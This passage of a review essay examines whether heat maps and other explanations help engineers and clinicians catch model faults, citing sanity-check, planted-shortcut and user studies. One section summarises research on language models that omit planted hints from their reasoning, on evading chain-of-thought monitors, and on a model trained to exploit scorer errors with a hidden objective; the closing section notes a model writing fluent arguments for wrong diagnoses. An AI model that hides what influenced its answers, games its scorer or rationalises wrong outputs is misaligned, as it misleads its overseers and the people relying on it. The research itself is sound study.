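The check is better at rejecting methods than at ranking them. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after the scrambling. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of upper layers can respond to it, so that patch of the map should be blank both before and after the scrambling. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly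 on the scrambling check but clearly beat gradients when the researchers covered parts of the image. Several of these researchers had helped to devise LRP. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation does as well as plain gradients on tasks designed to remove confounding factors.

Recent work mostly treats the check as a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to Aurora, a weather model, and three of the attribution methods produced nearly constant maps after full scrambling, as they should. The paper adds that passing does not establish scientific validity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the check necessary but not sufficient. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure,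 but they shared only 10.9% of their most important patches, about what chance would give.

### Planted faults in image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and examined up to 15 attribution methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and say, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend each model for sale. The testers saw the images, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map.

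| Planted fault | What the heat maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird in training stood against sky, every dog against bamboo | Strong emphasis on the background | Gave median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, with some still recommending the model |
| 10% of the training labels were wrong | Nearly the same maps as with correct labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) | Rejected the model, mainly because of its predictions |
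| Some weights reset to random values | No visible change for guided backpropagation and several related methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Test images came from outside the training categories | Similar-looking maps in some settings, with almost no agreement on the ranking of pixels for most methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The background fault was the one the explanations revealed. A model trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the shortcut. The maps had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 with the expected answer, but that answer was partly based on each method's own map of the empty background. When the maps were compared with a plain mask of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1.

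Most testers noticed that the heat map was in the wrong place, yet they rejected this model less firmly than the models with other faults. Those faults produced visibly wrong predictions, which anyone who knows dog breeds can spot without a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues accept that people might rely more on the explanation in a task where they have no expertise. Most of the evidence on whether faithful attributions help people comes from other experiments.

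Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied shortcuts that the user does not know about. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for reading X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital's text tag. To create such models, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to a clean image moved the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

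They tested four attribution methods. With the tag on hand X-rays, these gave the following similarities, where about 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and above 0.75 as high:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
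| Faulty against sound model, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the tag can therefore check the heat maps for tagged images, which will usually highlight the tag if it does. But the heat maps also highlight the tag to a fair extent when the model ignores it, so an engineer who used them alone would wrongly reject some sound models. None of the methods reliably detected blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

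The last row represents an engineer who has never thought of the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. The guided-backpropagation figure fits that conclusion well, but on their own scale the other three figures mean that the maps of the faulty and sound models look rather different, so I don't think the main difficulty is that the maps look alike.

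 The engineer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare with, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, had similar results. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad heat maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and saw TCAV, a method that scores how much a model depends on concepts chosen in advance.

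Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain evidence of a fault even when people cannot see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a second classifier to tell from a single explanation whether a model was faulty, and tested it on models it had not seen. With heat maps, it was right 83% of the time for a stripe, 80% for a small square and 72% for noise, where guessing gives 50%. On images of the affected class, it was right 90% of the time even when the stripe was absent. The result shows that heat maps contain traces of a shortcut, which is useful if engineers can guess which shortcuts to train a detector on. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples of models with exactly the fault it was tested on, so the result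 doesn't show that it would detect a new one.

### Newer searches for shortcuts

Ordinary accuracy tests can make a planted shortcut look like an improvement. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the "happy" recordings in an emotional speech collection. The model's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch that made a model mistake ships for dogs. As the patch became more common in training, it became more visible, with a larger share of the highest attribution scores falling inside it.

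Much of the work since the Adebayo studies replaces a person looking at one heat map with a program comparing many. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) covers an older technique that clusters the heat maps of many images, so that images the model handles by an odd strategy stand out as a group. A person still has to recognise the strategy as odd. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most heat-map analyses for assuming that people can see the cue. For example, models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, although the relevant signs may be invisible to people. The paper's automated audit looks for image regions whose importance varies with an attribute such as sex. The user still has to supply the attribute, as in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple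 Shortcut Groups* (2026), which groups recurring spatial patterns of shortcuts.

*UNMASK* (2026) goes further by testing text classifiers without a list of suspected attributes. It first searches the training data for attributes that are unusually common or rare with some label, then tests causally which of these the classifier relies on. The second step matters because a model may not use many of the coincidences in its training data. A plant could likewise search its records for anything that happened to coincide with leaks, such as the worn pump, and then test the model's response to each. This wouldn't find a coincidence missing from the records.

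### Two explanations of the same plant fault

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 controls. The simulation has 20 predefined disturbances, so researchers know what is wrong with the plant in each run. Gravanis and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the disturbance, then applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to its diagnoses and averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each disturbance began.

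In most cases the two methods picked out the same variables. When the cooling water entering the reactor changed temperature, both gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve. They disagreed about four disturbances, including a random variation in the composition of one of the feeds. The network identified that disturbance with 99% accuracy, but the normalised scores were very different:

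| Variable | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling-water valve | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | −0.24 | 2.28 |

One display would lead an operator to start with the reactor's cooling system, and the other with the compressor. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because its top variables had strayed further from their normal behaviour, which they expect of parts close to the root cause. This reasoning about the plant makes the SHAP scores more plausible but doesn't show which variables the network used. Replacing the compressor reading with a normal one and rerunning the network would have tested that more directly. The known fault was in the plant rather than in the network, and the network diagnosed it correctly, so the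 study provides little evidence about whether either method would expose a wrong diagnosis.

Some disagreement is to be expected, since the methods calculate different things. Take the earlier two-sensor model, with fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, and let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (normal) to 1 (abnormal). Both of these formulas give the same four probabilities:

$$f_1 = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.4ab \qquad f_2 = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.4ab^2$$

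Shapley scores that treat an absent sensor as normal use only those four outputs, so they are 0.5 and 0.3 for both formulas. Integrated Gradients also depends on how each formula behaves between those four points, and it gives 0.5 and 0.3 for the first formula but about 0.43 and 0.37 for the second. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) discusses common situations in which the two methods agree and others in which they don't.

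Both sets of scores in this example are correct by their own definitions, which fits the view of Biecek and Samek that different methods explain slightly different things. But disagreement can also come from flaws in the methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared attribution methods on the same language models and found different biases, so at least some of the methods must add a bias of their own. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) warn that even approximate SHAP scores calculated with two random seeds may highlight different inputs. Engineers can therefore use a second attribution method to spot possible problems, but not to settle which explanation to believe.

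### Planted cues and hidden objectives in language models

To test whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers plant a cue in the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always "A". The models shifted towards "A" on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by one of the study's planted biases, only one mentioned the bias.

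*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and kept the cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Written reasoning that leaves out the hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

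The result may be less bleak for harder tasks. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when they had to write out the steps to complete the task. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but it has to write out a long calculation to complete it.

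In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a faulty aim in a model by training it to exploit errors in the automatic scoring system used in its training. For example, the model learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher, and added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only send it questions did not. Searching the training data was very productive because it included documents about the scorer's errors. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the root cause in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

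Some of the teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the scrambling check to this technique and found that features from networks with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those from trained networks. A feature with a sensible label is therefore something to investigate further with experiments on the model.

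### Suspected and unsuspected faults

The teams in the hidden-objective study knew there was something to find, an advantage that a hospital or a power plant lacks. If they had found nothing, they would have known to keep looking. A plant engineer who inspects a model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the inspection missed a fault.

Suspecting a particular fault also greatly reduces the work. An engineer at the chemical plant who distrusts the compressor reading has one thing to test. An engineer with no suspicion has 53 variables to test individually, as well as 1,378 pairs and 23,426 groups of three, and the fault may lie in something that isn't a variable, like the blur in the X-rays. Programs can do much of this searching, but they only list things that influence the model. Someone then has to decide which of those things shouldn't influence it, and Adebayo and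 colleagues note in their 2022 study that this takes expertise in the subject. The decision is easy for a hospital's text tag but not for something like the pump vibration.

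## Experiments with heat maps and highlighted data

An explanation that helps an engineer find a planted fault may not help an operator who has a few minutes to decide a single case. Researchers test this in controlled experiments where all participants judge cases with a model's advice on the screen, but only some also see a heat map or highlighted data.

### Choosing the comparison

If people with advice and heat maps do better than people working alone, the improvement may come entirely from the advice. To measure what the heat maps add, researchers also have to test people who see only the advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction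 and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map added. Without the middle step, the researchers would have credited "explainable AI" with the full gain of 6 percentage points, although 5.2 of them came from the prediction alone.

The remaining 0.8 points were not statistically significant. They may have come from practice rather than the heat maps, since the surgeons went through the conditions in sequence. Thirty-one percent of the changes the surgeons made in response to the heat maps were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of improved diagnosis, although they note elsewhere that the heat map added no significant improvement.

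Researchers also have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, because an explanation can help with one and hurt with the other. Only 6 of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations affect the acceptance of wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported that explanations increased it. Greater trust can mean that people rely too much on the model, so these results provide little evidence about safety.

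### Biased models and misleading highlights

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested both points at once in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's condition. They assessed two cases unaided and six with a model's estimates, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with those estimates. In three of the six cases, the estimates came from a deliberately biased model. One such model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over.

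The clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Source of the estimates | Estimates only | Estimates and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points the clinicians had lost. The 95% confidence interval for this gain is −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect or done slight harm. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than with no model.

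This is discouraging because a shortcut based on a patient's age is the kind of fault that heat maps should expose. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the estimate was worthless, and then diagnose the patient from the remaining evidence. The experiment measured only the final diagnoses, so it doesn't show at which step clinicians went wrong. Some may never have looked closely at the heat map. Others may have found it strange and still been swayed by the estimate.

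People sometimes react to a strange explanation, but that isn't enough to catch wrong decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to infer someone's occupation from a short biography, with a model's recommendation and highlighted words. Some participants saw highlighted words that were relevant to the job, and others saw words that revealed the person's gender.

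When the highlights pointed to gender, participants overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the highlights looked relevant to the job, participants tended to follow the recommendations, including errors that fitted the stereotypes. Highlights that looked relevant could therefore hide a biased pattern of errors. Neither kind of highlight helped participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

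By the earlier calculation about odd-looking reasons, the highlights gave participants little evidence of error because they looked about as odd for right recommendations as for wrong ones. The extra overrides could still make the outcome fairer if they corrected errors that had fallen mostly on one gender. But a warning that applies to every recommendation doesn't help an operator judge whether a particular one is wrong.

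### Predictions that outweigh the data

A hospital screen may already show the evidence against a wrong prediction. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested how people respond to such displays. Their participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant monitored patients remotely in ten cases, one after another, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

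All participants saw the patients' vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the experimental condition, the screen also showed a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, annotations marking relevant data, both, or neither. This design is better than most because it shows the effect of annotations both with and without a prediction.

According to Ohio State University's account of the study, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Performance could fall this far because participants rated their concern rather than giving right or wrong answers, so a bad enough prediction could make them worry about the wrong patients.

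The annotations had very little influence on the ratings. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that this indicator "swept everything else away". The screen's design may be partly responsible, because a reader can get an answer from the bar at a glance but has to combine several annotations to get one. A less prominent prediction might have produced a different result, but control rooms and wards are full of indicators designed to stand out so that busy people will notice them.

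The participants' inexperience is another possible reason, although Ohio State University says that the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how nurses in general would respond. But experienced doctors also ignored explanations in a study of prescribing. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors who had a median of 11 years' clinical experience. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. They saw some patients without advice, some with the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, some with a model's recommended doses, and some with the recommendation and a list of five features behind it.

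The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the list made almost no difference. For fluid, the average shift from the unaided dose was 90 millilitres an hour with the recommendation alone and 85 with the list as well. For vasopressor, the average shift was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors took about 80 seconds over each patient with or without the list, so they don't seem to have spent extra time studying it.

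The list was a weak explanation, though. The model sorts patients into 750 groups using more than 40 features and recommends a dose for each group. The list showed the five features on which the patient was closest to their group's average. A temperature that exactly matched the average could come first even if temperature had hardly any influence on the dose. The list therefore describes how typical the patient is of the group and isn't really an attribution.

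Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this because a model that finds patterns doctors have never noticed will give reasons that doctors find unconvincing. This could happen, but the way the list was constructed suggests a simpler explanation, that the features may have looked irrelevant to the dose because they were. If so, the doctors had identified neither an error in the model nor a discovery by it.

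The experiment also can't show whether ignoring the list was a mistake, because the correct doses weren't known. Nagendran and colleagues could measure how far the advice moved doctors, but not which advice was right. Perhaps the recommendation alone persuaded most doctors who were open to persuasion, leaving little for an explanation to add. The doctors' opinions don't settle the matter. On average, they rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the recommendations more closely.

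Ud Din and colleagues describe other experiments in which the advice was deliberately wrong. In the largest, which involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to accept wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result can't be due to an attribution method that misrepresented its model. In a smaller study, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on cases it had misclassified, regardless of the explanation's format.

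More detailed explanations can make decisions less accurate. When 28 clinicians assessed breast-cancer cases, they were most accurate with the simplest form of the model's advice, and less accurate when the display added the model's confidence, the location of the tumour and further information. They also found the fuller explanations harder to understand, and did not trust the model more because of them.

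### Inspecting circuit boards and X-rays

Heat maps did help in a factory. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which everyone saw a model's score from 0 to 100 and a random half also saw a heat map. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components, at about ten seconds each. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Participants knew that a score below 90 meant a likely defect or lesion and that the model could make mistakes.

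| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty cases that people identify as faulty and the share of sound cases that they identify as sound. This keeps the sound cases, which are more numerous, from dominating the result.

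Workers with heat maps were more likely to follow the model's advice when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. They were no slower, as both groups took about five seconds per picture. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the model's balanced accuracy of 95.6%, while workers with only the score were on average well below it. Advocates of explanations hope for results like these, which came from experienced workers doing a task very close to their normal job.

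Circuit boards are unusually easy to check. The heat map marks where a board differs from a faultless one, so the worker can look there to see whether a component is missing. Workers also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison. As with Fok and Weld's maze, the worker can check the answer whether or not the heat map is faithful to the model.

Senoner and colleagues write that the heat maps reflect no additional information in the model, since the score is the same. But they do give the worker more information, because a score of 62 indicates only that the board may have a fault, while a heat map also shows where to look. The experiment therefore shows the value of telling people where a suspected fault is, which isn't quite the same as showing them the model's reasons.

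Expertise may matter less than expected in a task like this, since almost anyone who knows where to look can see a missing component. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with untrained people recruited online. Heat maps raised their defect detection by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 11.0 for the factory workers, and their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7.

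A lung lesion is harder to judge. Lesions are often small and easy to overlook, and a radiologist who examines the highlighted area may still be unsure what it shows. A heat map can then support the model's answer without giving the radiologist a good way to check it. This may be why radiologists with heat maps overruled less of the wrong advice. However, Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the drop from 57.7% to 50.8%, so it could be due to chance.

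Checking the model's diagnosis was harder in Jabbour's experiment. The highlighted part of an X-ray could show a clinician that the model had a poor reason for diagnosing pneumonia, but not whether the patient had pneumonia. A list of influential sensors usually has the same limitation, unless it leads someone to a visible fault, such as a dripping pipe.

The error-catching results in each of Senoner's experiments rest on only five wrong outputs. The published accuracy figures imply that the model missed 2 of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 sound ones, and that on the X-rays it missed 2 of 7 lesions and wrongly flagged 3 of 43 images. For factory workers, the rise from 86.4% to 96.9% means the average worker overruled about 4.8 of the five wrong outputs instead of 4.3. The difference was statistically significant across workers, but it might not hold for another five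 images.

Heat maps are also better suited to catching false alarms than missed defects. When the model wrongly flags a board, the worker can check the highlighted spot, see that nothing is wrong, and dismiss the alarm. When the model misses a defect, the heat map may have nothing useful to highlight and could even draw attention away from the defect. Three of the five errors in each experiment were false alarms, and Senoner and colleagues do not report separate results for missed defects, which are usually the more serious errors in a safety system.

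Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one kind of task, visual inspection, and one kind of explanation. They also note that 14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, more than participants would normally see at work. This higher rate is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, since both saw the same images. But people who have not seen a defect for days may inspect a highlighted spot less carefully than people who see one in every seven images.

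### How average accuracy hides missed errors

The radiologists' average accuracy rose although they overruled less of the wrong advice, much as in the earlier example of 100 diagnoses. A short formula shows how large the effect can be. Let $q$ be the share of advice that is right, $a$ the share of right advice that people follow, and $c$ the share of wrong advice that they overrule. For a yes-or-no question, the share of correct decisions is

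$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,c$$

The model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so $q$ is 0.9, and a change in how people treat right advice affects accuracy nine times as much as the same change for wrong advice. With heat maps, radiologists followed right advice 9.7 percentage points more often, which raised their accuracy by 8.7 points. They overruled wrong advice 6.9 points less often, which lowered their accuracy by 0.7 points. Overall, their accuracy rose from about 71% to 79%.

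The more accurate a model is, the less the cases it gets wrong affect radiologists' average accuracy. If the model had been right 99% of the time and the radiologists with heat maps had never overruled its wrong advice, their average accuracy would still have risen from about 72% to 81%. Anyone who saw only this average would favor the heat maps, even though the radiologists using them would no longer be catching the model's mistakes.

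Balanced accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because it gives equal weight to images with and without lesions rather than to right and wrong advice. It rose by 4.7 points for the radiologists, and Senoner and colleagues reasonably count this as an improvement. Hospitals that want to know whether radiologists can catch the model's errors need the two rates in the table, with enough wrong outputs to estimate the second rate properly.

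Catching fewer errors can be acceptable if people also accept more right outputs. Per 50 X-rays, the average radiologist with a heat map accepted about 4.4 more right outputs and 0.35 more wrong ones than the average radiologist without one. If all errors of each kind were equally harmful, the heat maps would be worthwhile unless accepting a wrong output did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Both groups found the same share of lesions, but those with heat maps wrongly reported lesions in about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of 14. The heat maps seem worthwhile for this set of images, but they might not be in a power plant, where accepting a wrong output could be far more than 13 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

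A similar caution applies to the results for the standard model in Jabbour's experiment. Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above their unaided level when the model's advice came with heat maps and 2.9 points when it didn't, so a study limited to that model would have made heat maps look mildly useful. Only the cases with the biased model showed that they offered little protection. To test whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers therefore have to include plenty of wrong advice on purpose, even though this makes the experiment less like ordinary work. People who see many obvious errors may also become more suspicious than they would be on a ward where the model is nearly always right.

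### Better and worse explanations

An explanation may fail to help people because it is inaccurate. Baer and colleagues tested how much an explanation's accuracy matters by giving 200 online participants an invented task. Each participant saw a jagged line with a heat map over it and predicted whether a simulated AI would put the line in class A or class B. The answer depended on whether the line had a peak or a valley at one particular place. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heat map to find that place.

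Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted area so that it overlapped the right place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, with a different group of participants for each level. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern afterwards |
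|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 people |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 people |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 people |

Participants did little better with a heat map that was 70% correct than with one that was 55% correct, and they barely beat chance with either. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Small improvements in faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users if the explanation stays below some threshold, which in this study was somewhere between 70% and 100%. Other tasks could have very different thresholds, and the usual faithfulness scores don't translate into percentages of overlap.

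Perfect heat maps did not guarantee understanding either. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When asked what pattern the AI used, some described only the coloured areas, apparently ignoring the line underneath. Of the 23 who predicted well, 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 reported none. An operator might likewise learn to predict a model's answers from its heat maps without learning anything true about the plant.

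Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. About 40% of those shown heat maps with 70% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although they could hardly predict it at all. Among those shown perfect heat maps, 59% agreed. Asking operators whether an explanation is clear is therefore a bad way to find out whether it works.

The experiment did not test whether heat maps help people catch errors, because the simulated AI was always right. It also had no group without a heat map, so it can't show whether the less accurate heat maps misled people or were merely uninformative. Baer and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary the accuracy of the AI and the explanation separately. That would cover the most important case for catching errors, in which a model relies on a shortcut and the heat map accurately shows it.

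Experiments with real attribution methods have found an even looser connection between how well an explanation reflects the model and how much it helps people. Baer and colleagues describe two experiments that compared heat maps for photographs. In one, scores for how well the heat maps reflected the model bore no relation to how well people and the model performed together. In the other, the scores had no clear link with how well people could predict the model, and for some sets of pictures, higher scores went with worse predictions. People can often recognise what is in a photograph without help, so the quality of a heat map has less effect on how well they do.

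Doctors did react when researchers replaced reasonable explanations with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first unaided, then with a model's recommended dose, and then with both the dose and a list of the factors behind it. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses. The clinicians' average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin unaided to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the list as well.

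The total improvement was statistically significant, but neither step was significant by itself. The clinicians saw the same patients each time, in the same order of conditions, though at least a week apart, so some of the final improvement may come from practice. He and colleagues suggest that in some settings a model may be of no use without explanations, but this experiment doesn't show that, because the dose alone and the added list brought almost equal improvements. Confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. The list improved the more senior clinicians' confidence more than their accuracy.

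In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the lists without telling the clinicians, so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution. The explanations then helped less and in some cases did harm, especially to junior clinicians' decisions. He and colleagues take this as evidence that poor explanations are dangerous, which seems right for a system whose doses are usually good.

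The result can also be read more hopefully. If the clinicians moved away from a sensible dose because the reasons looked wrong, they had read the reasons and acted on them, as they must to catch errors. The same reaction to a wrong dose would have been useful. But the published measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so we can't tell from it whether the clinicians changed their doses or only felt less sure of them. He and colleagues also don't separate good recommendations from bad ones in the main experiment.

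The researchers had adjusted the unshuffled explanations to agree with medical knowledge. Specialists reviewed the original explanations, and engineers turned their objections into constraints on how the system calculated each factor's contribution. The overlap between the factors the specialists considered most important and the system's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the model that recommended the doses stayed the same, so the constraints could have hidden its oddities from the clinicians.

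In one example, a patient's blood sugar had risen after their insulin was cut. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, and He and colleagues corrected the explanation because it contradicted medical knowledge. But if the model did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation was faithful and had exposed a mistake in the model. The researchers also faulted SHAP because its scores showed no significant link between age and insulin dose, although the model may have made little use of age. Constraints of this kind also prevent discoveries, because clinicians can't find a real but unknown pattern in the explanations if the system removes everything that isn't already in the guidelines.

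## Experiments with written explanations and the conditions that change results

Language models make plausible explanations cheap, because they can write a fluent argument for any diagnosis they receive, right or wrong.

### Skin diagnosis with written reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how these arguments affect people. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from an image classifier, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Each person received one of four forms of advice: the classifier's prediction and confidence alone, a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the predicted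 diagnosis, or a written explanation.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images, wrote the explanations. It received the photograph, the classifier's diagnosis and an instruction to explain the reason for that diagnosis. The tests with planted hints showed that a model's written reasoning about its own answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In this experiment, the explanations had no connection to how the classifier worked, and GPT-4V produced arguments for wrong diagnoses as readily as for right ones.

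Without advice, people were right about 69.7% of the photographs. The table shows how the advice changed that figure, in percentage points.

| Form of advice | When the classifier was right | When the classifier was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

With written explanations, people's accuracy rose the most when the classifier was right and fell the most when it was wrong. Neither change on its own differed significantly from the change with the prediction alone, but the gap between them was significantly larger. The explanations therefore made people's accuracy depend more on whether the classifier was right.

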